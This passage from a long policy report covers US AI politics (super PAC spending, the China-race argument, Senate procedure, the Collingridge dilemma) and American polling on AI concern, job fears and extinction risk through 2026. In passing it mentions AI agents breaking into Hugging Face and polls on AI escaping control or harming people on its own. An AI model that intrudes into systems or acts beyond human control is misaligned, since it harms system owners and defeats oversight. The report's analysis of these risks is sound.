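Campaign money lets an industry back its lobbying with a threat. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. The cryptocurrency industry had shown how to use one in 2024, when it raised a very large sum and spent it against candidates who wanted stricter rules and in support of friendly candidates in both parties.

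Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, copied this approach. It wants light federal rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei himself gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

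Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit. Of the 48 candidates it supported, 41 (85 percent) won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided at the time. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 percent) won. An independent tracker cited by Stan counted $79 million of AI super PAC money across 68 House and Senate seats. That is far less than the two networks' combined total, so Public First's figure may include spending that the tracker doesn't count.

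The win rates are very weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, where the candidates it supported were likely to win anyway. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

In the two most expensive races, the side that spent more backed the losing candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's best-known victory did not put an opponent of regulation on the ballot. In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit, or $4.8 million according to Stan, supporting the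 Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", beat her in a strongly Republican state.

Political spending could still scare legislators away from regulation in ways that campaign filings don't show. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores, for example, might decide not to write a similar law. The threat did not stop everyone in Congress, where members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act a month after Bores lost. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats in November with help from Public First.

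Leading the Future could not count on the candidates it backed either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. No AI super PAC existed before August 2025, so this money can't explain why Congress did nothing in the two years after Altman's testimony.

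### The race with China

"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vice President JD Vance said at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing that May called "Winning the AI Race", where he credited America's lead in the internet economy to light regulation in the 1990s and contrasted it with Europe. Trump has said "Whoever wins AI wins", and in July David Sacks, his adviser on AI at the time, and two other officials introduced the administration's AI plan by describing a race for global dominance. They argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

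Even people who fear losing control of AI have reason to take this argument seriously. If American rules slow American companies and nobody slows the Chinese ones, the first very powerful system may come from a laboratory that American law doesn't cover. A country that stopped alone would take on all the disadvantages of stopping and might be no safer.

Companies use the China argument too. In March 2025, OpenAI offered to work with the US government in return for regulatory relief, and stressed competition from China. Two months later, at Cruz's hearing, Altman said that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, though in 2023 he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Tanglis and O'Grady found a new trade group for data centers promising to strengthen national security "in the AI race against China". Some of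 the China argument's apparent influence may therefore be due to lobbying, and vice versa.

Supporters of regulation reply that American companies can follow safety rules without losing their lead, and whether they are right depends on the rule. A government review that delays each release by 30 days would shorten the lead in released products by about a month, and the loss would not grow if the companies kept working during the review. A rule that slowed the research itself by a fifth would shorten the lead by 2.4 months in the first year and another 2.4 in the second. Publishing a safety plan would barely affect the lead by comparison.

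Competition with China is therefore a good argument against a pause that only one country observes, but a poor argument against incident reports or outside audits. Some rules could even protect the US lead, since requiring companies to guard their models against theft would make the models harder for foreign governments to steal. Amodei has called for both tight limits on selling advanced chips to China and a national law requiring AI companies to disclose how they test their models. Chinese companies also face binding rules on AI services.

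American policy has not always put keeping the lead over China in AI first. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved buyers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but the sales also give those companies better chips. According to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), his administration used export controls in June 2026 to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, and the company's models went offline. Despite the race with China, this was a harsher restriction on a leading American developer than anything in California's law.

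Rivalry with China probably helps explain why Trump refused a slowdown, since he gave it as his reason. It explains less about Congress, where the Senate rejected Cruz's moratorium on state AI laws even though supporters had presented it as a way to win the race with China.

### Why bills die in Congress

A bill has to pass the House and the Senate in identical form and then get the president's signature. In the Senate most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block one that the majority wants. After the midterms, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told people who want AI regulation that it "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

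Lobbying and the workings of Congress reinforce each other. A bill has to get through every stage to become law, so opponents can stop it by winning at just one, and money that couldn't get a bill passed may be enough to block one. The same obstacles frustrated the industry when it wanted Congress to override state laws.

Disorder in Congress also made AI regulation harder to pass in 2023. Five months after Altman's testimony, the House spent much of October without a speaker, shortly after Congress had narrowly avoided a government shutdown. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) described a general sense in Washington that individual policy bills weren't going to advance. A shortage of proposals was not the obstacle, since members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October 2026, according to a count that POGO cites.

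Congress can still legislate on AI when few people object. The Take It Down Act of 2025, on fake intimate images, went through the same procedures and passed the House by 409 votes to 2. Unlike a law on frontier models, it dealt with a harm that everyone could understand and had the support of large technology companies, including Meta.

Britain's example suggests that Washington might not have passed a law even without the obstacles in Congress. A British government with a large majority can pass almost any bill it likes. The Labour Party won such a majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to create them.

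### The Collingridge dilemma

Some of the delay may come from a problem with new technology now called the Collingridge dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

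It was hard to know early on what rules AI would need. A legislator who took the warnings of 2014 seriously could not have said what a law should require, and even the EU had to add the duties for general-purpose models to its AI Act after the first draft. Lawmakers who write detailed rules for current systems risk regulating systems that companies have already replaced.

More than 1,000 companies and other organisations lobbied on AI issues in 2025, up from just over 300 in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady found that most of this lobbying came from outside the traditional technology sector. Hospitals, banks, film studios and weapons makers now have a stake in AI law. In October 2026 Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to Infobae. A rule that would have affected a few laboratories in 2020 would now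 affect a good part of the stock market.

Governments have options besides acting too early or too late. Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to keep looking for errors. A law that makes companies report incidents and describe their tests is fairly easy to repeal, and it gives lawmakers some of the information they lack at the start. The dilemma is therefore a better argument against detailed technical rules than against disclosure requirements.

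### Is the delay on AI unusual?

The closest American precedent is privacy. In 1973 a government advisory committee recommended a law requiring fair handling of personal data in all computerised record systems. Congress passed the Privacy Act the next year, but it covers only federal agencies. Later laws dealt with medical records, banks and children's data, but Congress has never passed a general privacy law for companies.

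In July 2022 a House committee approved a federal privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker, objected that it would weaken the protections Californians already had under state law, and the full House never voted on it. By then the European Union had applied a general privacy law for four years. AI regulation has followed much the same course. Europe and California have passed laws, while Washington argues over whether federal law should override state laws. Since the privacy bill stalled without a race against China or a dispute about human extinction, the workings of Congress look like a larger part of the explanation.

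Other dangers took even longer to regulate. The European Environment Agency collected histories of such cases in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The table compares three of the cases with privacy and frontier AI.

| Danger | Early warning or call | First binding national rule | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust in Britain | 1898, a factory inspector's report | 1931, limits on dust in factories | 33 years |
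| Lead in petrol in the United States | 1925, doctors at a federal conference | 1973, federal limits on lead | 48 years |
| Gases that damage the ozone layer, in the United States | 1974, a paper by two chemists | 1978, ban in most aerosol sprays | 4 years |
| Companies' use of personal data in the United States | 1973, an advisory committee | No general law | More than 50 years |
| Frontier AI in the United States | 2023, the pause letter and Altman's testimony | October 2023, Biden's reporting duty, revoked in 2025; no federal statute | Months for the order, more than three years for a statute |

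By these standards, the wait for a law on AI is not unusually long, though this depends on the starting date. Counting from Turing's broadcast in 1951 makes AI one of the slowest cases, but Turing did not ask for a rule, and nobody could have written a sensible one at the time.

Regulation came fastest in the ozone case, for reasons that partly apply to AI. A few companies made the ozone-depleting gases, just as a few now make frontier models. But spray-can manufacturers could switch to something else, while a company that wants a frontier model has no harmless substitute. Leaded petrol is a less encouraging precedent, because the industry worked for decades under a voluntary limit that health officials had suggested in the 1920s.

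The agency mostly chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, so its histories can't show how often early warnings are right. For its second volume, two researchers reviewed 88 cases that critics had called needless alarms and found only four in which governments had clearly regulated a danger that didn't exist. Most of the cases involved chemicals, medicines or other hazards whose effects scientists could study in animals or count in hospital records, but nobody can measure the danger of losing control of AI in those ways.

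## How has public concern about AI changed since the mid-2010s?

Legislators find it easier to refuse a lobbyist when voters are pushing the other way, so it matters how worried American voters were about AI and when they became worried. No pollster has asked the same question in the same words since the mid-2010s, and the evidence comes from several polling series that each cover part of the period. Together they show that the public was wary of AI long before ChatGPT and became more concerned between December 2022 and August 2023. The national figure on the best of the repeated questions has hardly changed since then, although the gap in concern between younger and older people has reversed.

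### What people thought before ChatGPT

In the spring of 2015, a few months after Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AIs would supersede humans, the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 adults by telephone what the effect on society would be "if computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". Forty-two percent expected more harm than good, 11 percent expected more good than harm, and 43 percent expected about equal amounts. When the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked the same question in 1987, 39 percent expected more harm and 20 percent expected more good.

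Thirty percent of the people Monmouth called had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and only 12 percent had heard a lot about recent developments. Those who had heard nothing were the most pessimistic, with 51 percent expecting more harm than good, compared with 33 percent of those who had heard a lot.

Northeastern University and Gallup found much more positive attitudes in a mail survey of 3,297 adults, conducted in September and October 2017 and published in 2018. Seventy-nine percent said AI had affected their own lives positively so far, and 74 percent expected the same in ten years. The AI that people used at the time was mostly in things like navigation programs and streaming services, which few people have reason to fear. But 73 percent of respondents thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created.

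In that survey, 76 percent of respondents thought AI would fundamentally change how people work and live, and 77 percent of that group expected the effect to be positive. That is about 59 percent of everyone surveyed. The 77 percent figure is often presented misleadingly. *General attitudes toward AI*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, cites it as the share of Americans who expected a positive effect.

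Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, researchers at the center, surveyed Americans in 2018. They defined AI as computer systems that do things usually requiring human intelligence, then named five current uses, picked at random from a list of 14 that included translation and diagnosing disease. After reading this, 41 percent supported developing AI further, 22 percent opposed it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. The list of helpful uses probably made some people more favorable to AI than Monmouth's question about a hypothetical thinking machine would have. Support was 57 percent among people with a four-year degree and 29 percent among those who had not gone beyond high school.

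Zhang and Dafoe found that the public did not consider AI an urgent danger. When respondents rated 15 possible global risks over the next ten years, harm from AI ranked among the less likely and less severe. Although 82 percent agreed that AI or robots need careful management, this is weak evidence of worry, because people can easily agree with that statement without being worried. Most respondents also thought that Google Search, Google Translate and Netflix's recommendations did not use AI.

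Monmouth repeated its 2015 questions in late January 2023. Monmouth University Poll (2023) found that 41 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, almost exactly the same as in 2015, although the share who had heard a lot about AI had nearly tripled to 35 percent. But a real change of five or six points between the two polls could have gone undetected. The 2023 poll reached only 805 people and had a margin of error of 5.7 points after adjustment for sampling and weighting. The published 2015 margin of 3.1 points does not include that adjustment.

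### The jump of 2023

The best series since then comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked random samples of adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The national figures below are from Pew's record of the question. The last two columns give the share in two age groups who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

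| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

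Concern rose by 15 points, 14 of them in the eight months between December 2022 and August 2023. Most of that rise seems to have come from people with mixed feelings, since the "equally both" share fell by ten points and the "more excited" share by five. The "more excited" share halved over the whole period, from 18 to 9 percent.

A second source shows a similar change, though its timing is less precise. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens TechPulse Report reveals increased pessimism about AI's impact on everyday life* (2023) found that the share of adults who thought AI's benefits for everyday life outweighed the negatives fell from 48 percent in 2021 to 38 percent by the summer of 2023. Optimism fell most among people with more education and higher incomes, the groups that had been most enthusiastic about AI in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

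The latest rise in Pew's series, from 50 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in 2026, is too small to show that opinion changed. If the earlier surveys were as precise as the one in June 2026, the margin of error for the difference between any two of them is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Even if opinion had not changed, two such surveys would differ by two points or more about one time in eight. Rounding adds further uncertainty, because the unrounded figures could be anywhere from one to three points apart.

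The rise from 37 to 52 percent is about six times the margin of error, so chance can't account for it. This holds even if the assumption about the earlier surveys is badly wrong. For chance to be a plausible explanation, the 2021 survey would need a margin of nearly 15 points, which is what a random sample of about 43 people would give. By contrast, the two-point rise would be distinguishable from chance only if the 2025 survey had a margin below 0.9 points, which requires a random sample of more than 12,000 people.

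Nor can the change of wording after 2021 explain the jump from 38 to 52 percent, which is between two surveys with identical wording.

### Young and old changed places

The national level of concern has stayed flat since 2023 because changes in two age groups roughly cancelled out. Concern rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. Both changes are twice the margin of error, which is nearly 6 points for a comparison between two groups that each make up a fifth of Pew's 2026 sample.

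Adults over 65 were the most concerned group in 2023, at 61 percent, compared with 42 percent of adults under 30. By 2026, Pew described the two groups as equally concerned. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent.

Young adults were less worried about AI than older adults in the mid-2010s, but this had reversed by 2026. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 33 percent of adults under 35 expected more harm than good from AI, compared with 47 percent of those 55 and over. In a 2017 Northeastern and Gallup poll, 89 percent of respondents aged 18 to 35 said AI had been good for their lives. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and older, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data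 centers*.

### Democrats overtook Republicans

In Pew's early surveys, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but the gap later closed. The early gap matches Zhang and Dafoe's finding in 2018 that Democrats were more supportive of developing AI, even after allowing for education and income.

By 2026 Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans on several questions. In the October ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of independents said AI was bad for society, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. Fox News (2026) found in April that 61 percent of Democratic voters and 64 percent of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, and listed both groups among the main sources of pessimism.

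The president may have contributed to the gap between the parties. Voters often follow their party's leaders, and since January 2025 a Republican president has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about it. None of these polls tests that explanation, and Republicans are far from enthusiastic about AI, with nearly half calling it bad for society. The gap is still modest compared with those on most political issues in the United States.

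### Other questions, other trends

Answers to Pew's question have changed little since 2023, but answers to some other repeated questions have kept shifting. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked adults in April 2025 and again in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44 to 55 percent, while "more good" fell from 38 to 34 percent and the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent. It looks as if many previously undecided people came to expect more harm. The share expecting more harm in education also rose, from 54 to 64 percent.

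The March poll surveyed 1,397 adults, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, which is a large enough sample to rule out chance as the explanation for an 11-point rise. But the figure was little changed at 53 percent at the end of September, after the Hugging Face break-in and a month of alarming statements by people inside the AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

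Worry also grew among registered voters. In December 2025, 63 percent told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so a change of more than about four points is unlikely to be chance. The increase was 13 points among voters under 30 and 10 among Democrats, so the level of worry among Republicans can't have changed much.

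Fox's result is compatible with Pew's. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is very frightened now gives Pew the same answer both times, but Fox's question detects the change. The two polls also covered different populations, because Fox surveyed only registered voters.

In a third series, by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Semafor describes the rise as a turn for the worse after two years of improving attitudes. Quinnipiac's figure for 2026 was much higher, at 55 percent, but its poll only let people choose between more harm and more good. Gallup also offered the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose.

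Gallup's three answer options closely resemble Monmouth's, and the share of Americans expecting or seeing more harm than good has changed little across the surveys. It was 39 percent in 1987, 42 percent in 2015, 41 percent in January 2023 and 39 percent in 2026. The questions were not identical, and the 1987 one was about machines that few people had encountered. The share expecting more good than harm changed more, falling from 20 percent in 1987 to at most about 9 percent of Gallup's respondents in 2026.

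Americans have become more negative about AI's growing role in daily life, and they expect more harm from it in their own lives. It is doubtful that they have turned against the technology overall, since scepticism was the usual answer all along.

### Jobs come first

Job loss is the most persistent worry about AI and one of the oldest. The table lists several polls with the wording each used. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

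| Poll | Date | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | March–April 2015 | Thinking machines will hurt jobs and the economy | 72% |
| Northeastern University and Gallup | September–October 2017 | AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 73% |
| Monmouth University Poll | January 2023 | Thinking machines will hurt jobs and the economy | 73% |
| Pew Research Center | August 2024 | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% |
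| Quinnipiac University Poll | April 2025 | AI will decrease the number of job opportunities | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | AI will decrease the number of job opportunities | 70% |
| CBS News | May 2026 | AI will decrease the number of jobs available | 65% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 71% |

Pew and Quinnipiac both recorded an increase in concern over the last two years. But in 2015, when the warnings in the news were mostly about robots and self-driving trucks, seven in ten Americans already expected machines to hurt employment. The questions in the table are worded too differently to show that concern fell and then recovered. Pew, for instance, offers "not sure" as an answer, and 14 to 16 percent chose it.

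The clearer change is in how close the danger seems. In 2017, 23 percent of workers were somewhat or very worried about losing their own job to new technology. When Quinnipiac asked respondents about AI making their jobs obsolete, 24 percent were concerned in May 2023, 21 percent in April 2025, and 30 percent in March 2026. More than two-thirds of workers are still unconcerned about their own job, while seven in ten adults expect fewer jobs for the country.

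People often expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves.

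Concern about personal data is almost as common as concern about jobs. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 percent of adults thought the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, while only 3 percent thought it would make it more secure. In 2017, 70 percent of Northeastern and Gallup's respondents already wanted the government to do more to regulate companies that use AI, to protect people's information and privacy. In the ABC poll, 73 percent rated AI hacking into secure computer systems as a high risk, more than for any other danger. Sixty-five percent said the same about the elimination of many jobs, 62 percent about people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 percent about human extinction.

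Every year, Chapman University in California asks Americans how much they fear each item on a long list, from influenza to biological warfare. In 2026, fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, as usual. AI replacing humans at work ranked lower, but in the top 25.

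Rankings like this can include only the fears that researchers ask about. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) puts fear of AI replacing people at work at 49.2 percent in 2025, but has no 2024 figure. The survey has covered fear of technology in general for much longer. In Chapman University's *America’s Top Fears 2015* (2015), a group of fears that included AI, robots, cyber-terrorism and the tracking of personal data ranked second, behind man-made disasters such as terrorist attacks.

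### Is AI moving too fast?

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In Pew's survey of February 2026, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, and 2 percent said it was too slow. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

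The two headline figures are almost identical even though the July break-in and the September warnings from inside the industry came between them. The polls worded their questions differently, so the figures can't be read as a trend, but they show no sign of a sudden swing. The share answering "about right" was larger in October, probably because almost nobody in the AP-NORC results was unsure, while 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

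An Economist/YouGov poll from May found a higher figure, 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which may explain some of the difference. In an earlier Fox News poll, about six in ten registered voters thought AI use was moving too quickly.

The Fox and AP-NORC polls also fit the reversal between generations. In the Fox poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was going too fast, but in October 2026 people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. The difference between the parties is larger, with about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans telling AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

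People who say AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want it to stop. In September, Quinnipiac offered people four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47 percent, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, which is roughly what the pause letter proposed. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. That result is less informative than Quinnipiac's because almost anyone can endorse "careful" development.

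### What caused the rise?

ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the 2023 jump in concern, but the jump did not show up in two polls taken within about two months of its release. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in a Pew survey that began on 12 December, concern was still at 38 percent. By the end of January, 60 percent of Monmouth's respondents had heard of products like ChatGPT that can write essays and hold conversations, yet their answers about harm to society were the same as in 2015. If ChatGPT had alarmed people immediately, the polls should have shown some sign of it by then, although Monmouth's was small enough to miss a modest change.

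News coverage fits the dates better. The release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Altman's testimony and the Statement on AI Risk all fell between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, as did many stories about students cheating, fake images and threatened jobs. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, so the warnings may have contributed. If they did, the public noticed them, and possibly believed them, within a few months.

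These polls can't show how much the warnings contributed, because Pew does not ask people why they changed their minds, and the everyday stories were about things that worry people more than extinction does. Coverage also doesn't explain later attitudes well, since warnings continued and grew more dramatic from 2023 to 2026 while national concern in Pew's surveys stayed the same. The people whom news stories could persuade may already have become more concerned.

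In 2015 the best-informed respondents were the least negative about AI, so hearing about it does not necessarily make people worry. At that time they had probably heard more about software winning quiz shows than about machines taking over their work.

Personal experience of AI is a third possibility, and it could raise or lower concern. People might grow comfortable with a tool they use every day, or they might worry more once they see how well it does their job. The 2026 Chapman survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. David Brancaccio, who reported the result for Marketplace, pointed out that he couldn't tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who already like AI use it more.

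Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI stayed level or rose, depending on the question, even as more people used it, which suggests that familiarity is not reassuring people on a large scale. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, though a change in wording makes the most recent increase uncertain. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025. Concern rose most among the young, who use chatbots most.

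AI use does not explain the 2023 jump in concern either. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) found that adults had become much warier of AI since 2021, although their knowledge of it and how often they thought they encountered it had not changed. Many people seem to find AI both useful and worrying. In Pew's February survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5 percent said chatbots hurt it.

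Distrust of technology companies is harder to test as an explanation because it predates the rise in concern. Fears about technology already ranked near the top of Chapman's list in 2015, and half of Americans were afraid of companies tracking their personal data in 2025. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why concern jumped in one particular half-year. It could explain why people reacted so badly to the news of 2023, since those who expect companies to misuse their data have little reason to welcome a more powerful product from similar companies. Distrust may also have grown recently. The share of respondents who told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 percent between April 2025 and March 2026.

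Worry about jobs is the most promising explanation for the later rise in concern among young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to mean fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent, and their general concern rose by 16 points. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs hardly changed, from 69 to 72 percent, and general concern fell by nine points. People starting their careers have more to lose if jobs disappear than people about to retire.

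General anxiety about the economy could be producing some of this concern. Chapman found that the share of people afraid of being unemployed, for any reason, rose from 30.1 percent in 2024 to 44.6 percent in 2025. People who fear for their jobs may blame AI because it is so widely discussed, even if their employer is cutting staff because of interest rates or tariffs. Talk of AI could also be making people afraid of unemployment, and Chapman's figures can't separate the two effects.

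## Do people believe the warnings that AI could escape control or end humanity?

People can worry about AI without expecting it to kill everyone, and the two concerns can be strongest in different age groups. In Pew's summer 2023 survey, older adults were more concerned than younger ones about AI in daily life. A few months earlier, YouGov had found the opposite pattern on extinction, with 60 percent of adults under 30 at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over.

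General concern about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether people believe the warnings of catastrophe. When pollsters ask directly, most Americans agree that AI could threaten humanity. Roughly a third call this likely or a high risk, and very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them.

### "Could" is easier to agree with than "will"

In polls taken between May and October 2026, the share of respondents who believed in the danger ranged from 17 percent to almost three in four, mainly because pollsters asked different questions. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports the highest figure, from Quinnipiac. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results of a poll of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is from CNA's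 *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, and the ABC figure is from The Pulse of NH. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 voters for the magazine The Argument.

| Poll (2026) | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Adults | AI could threaten human survival | Almost three in four |
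| Politico/Public First, September | Adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
| Politico/Public First, September | Adults | At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Adults | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
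| The Argument, May–June | Registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September | Adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Three of these rows come from a single question, so the headline depends on which answers are counted. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) added up the top three answers. An editor who counted only the top answer could have written that five in six Americans do not expect AI to destroy humanity. Still, the 17 percent who were almost certain are a large share, given that the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys never put the chance of such an outcome above 10 percent.

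People can agree that AI "could" threaten humanity even if they think the odds are one in a thousand. Government Technology reported that in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 58 percent of respondents agreed that AI could risk the future of humankind, but only 47 percent said AI was bad for humanity. At least 11 percent therefore thought AI could put humankind's future at risk but did not say it was bad for humanity.

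Most of these questions also don't specify a time frame. When YouGov asked in April 2023 about the end of the human race from any cause, about half of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely within the next thousand years, but only 18 percent thought so about the next ten. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will probably end humanity may mean generations from now, while the researchers who resigned in 2026 were talking about this decade.

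### How AI compares with other ways the world might end

Respondents to the same April 2023 YouGov survey were more concerned about some other possible causes of human extinction than about AI, which ranked fifth of nine. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. A pandemic followed at 53 percent, climate change at 52 percent, and AI at 46 percent. Fewer were concerned about an act of God, an asteroid, a worldwide inability to have children, or an alien invasion.

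AI ranked lower on likelihood than on concern. Forty-four percent thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which put it above only infertility and aliens. Sixty-two percent thought the same of an act of God, though fewer people were concerned about that than about AI, perhaps because they see little point in worrying about it.

Many people still saw nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction two years later. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

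Only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI, while no more than about 2 percent thought it likely and did name AI. Most of the voters who named AI must therefore have had some other reason, such as jobs.

### Losing control is easier to believe in than extinction

The public treats loss of human control and human extinction as separate dangers. In the August 2025 poll, 67 percent agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control, and 14 percent disagreed, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Agreement was nine points higher than for the same poll's statement about the future of humankind. The poll was taken almost a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

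"Consequences" is a broad word, though, and people who agreed may have been thinking of mass unemployment or widespread fake videos, which could both happen without an AI system escaping human control.

A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026 asked about something closer to the researchers' fear. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026; margin of error 2.5 points). Many people have both worries, but they seem to find harm by people using AI a little more believable than harm by AI acting on its own.

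### The Reuters/Ipsos figure that barely moved

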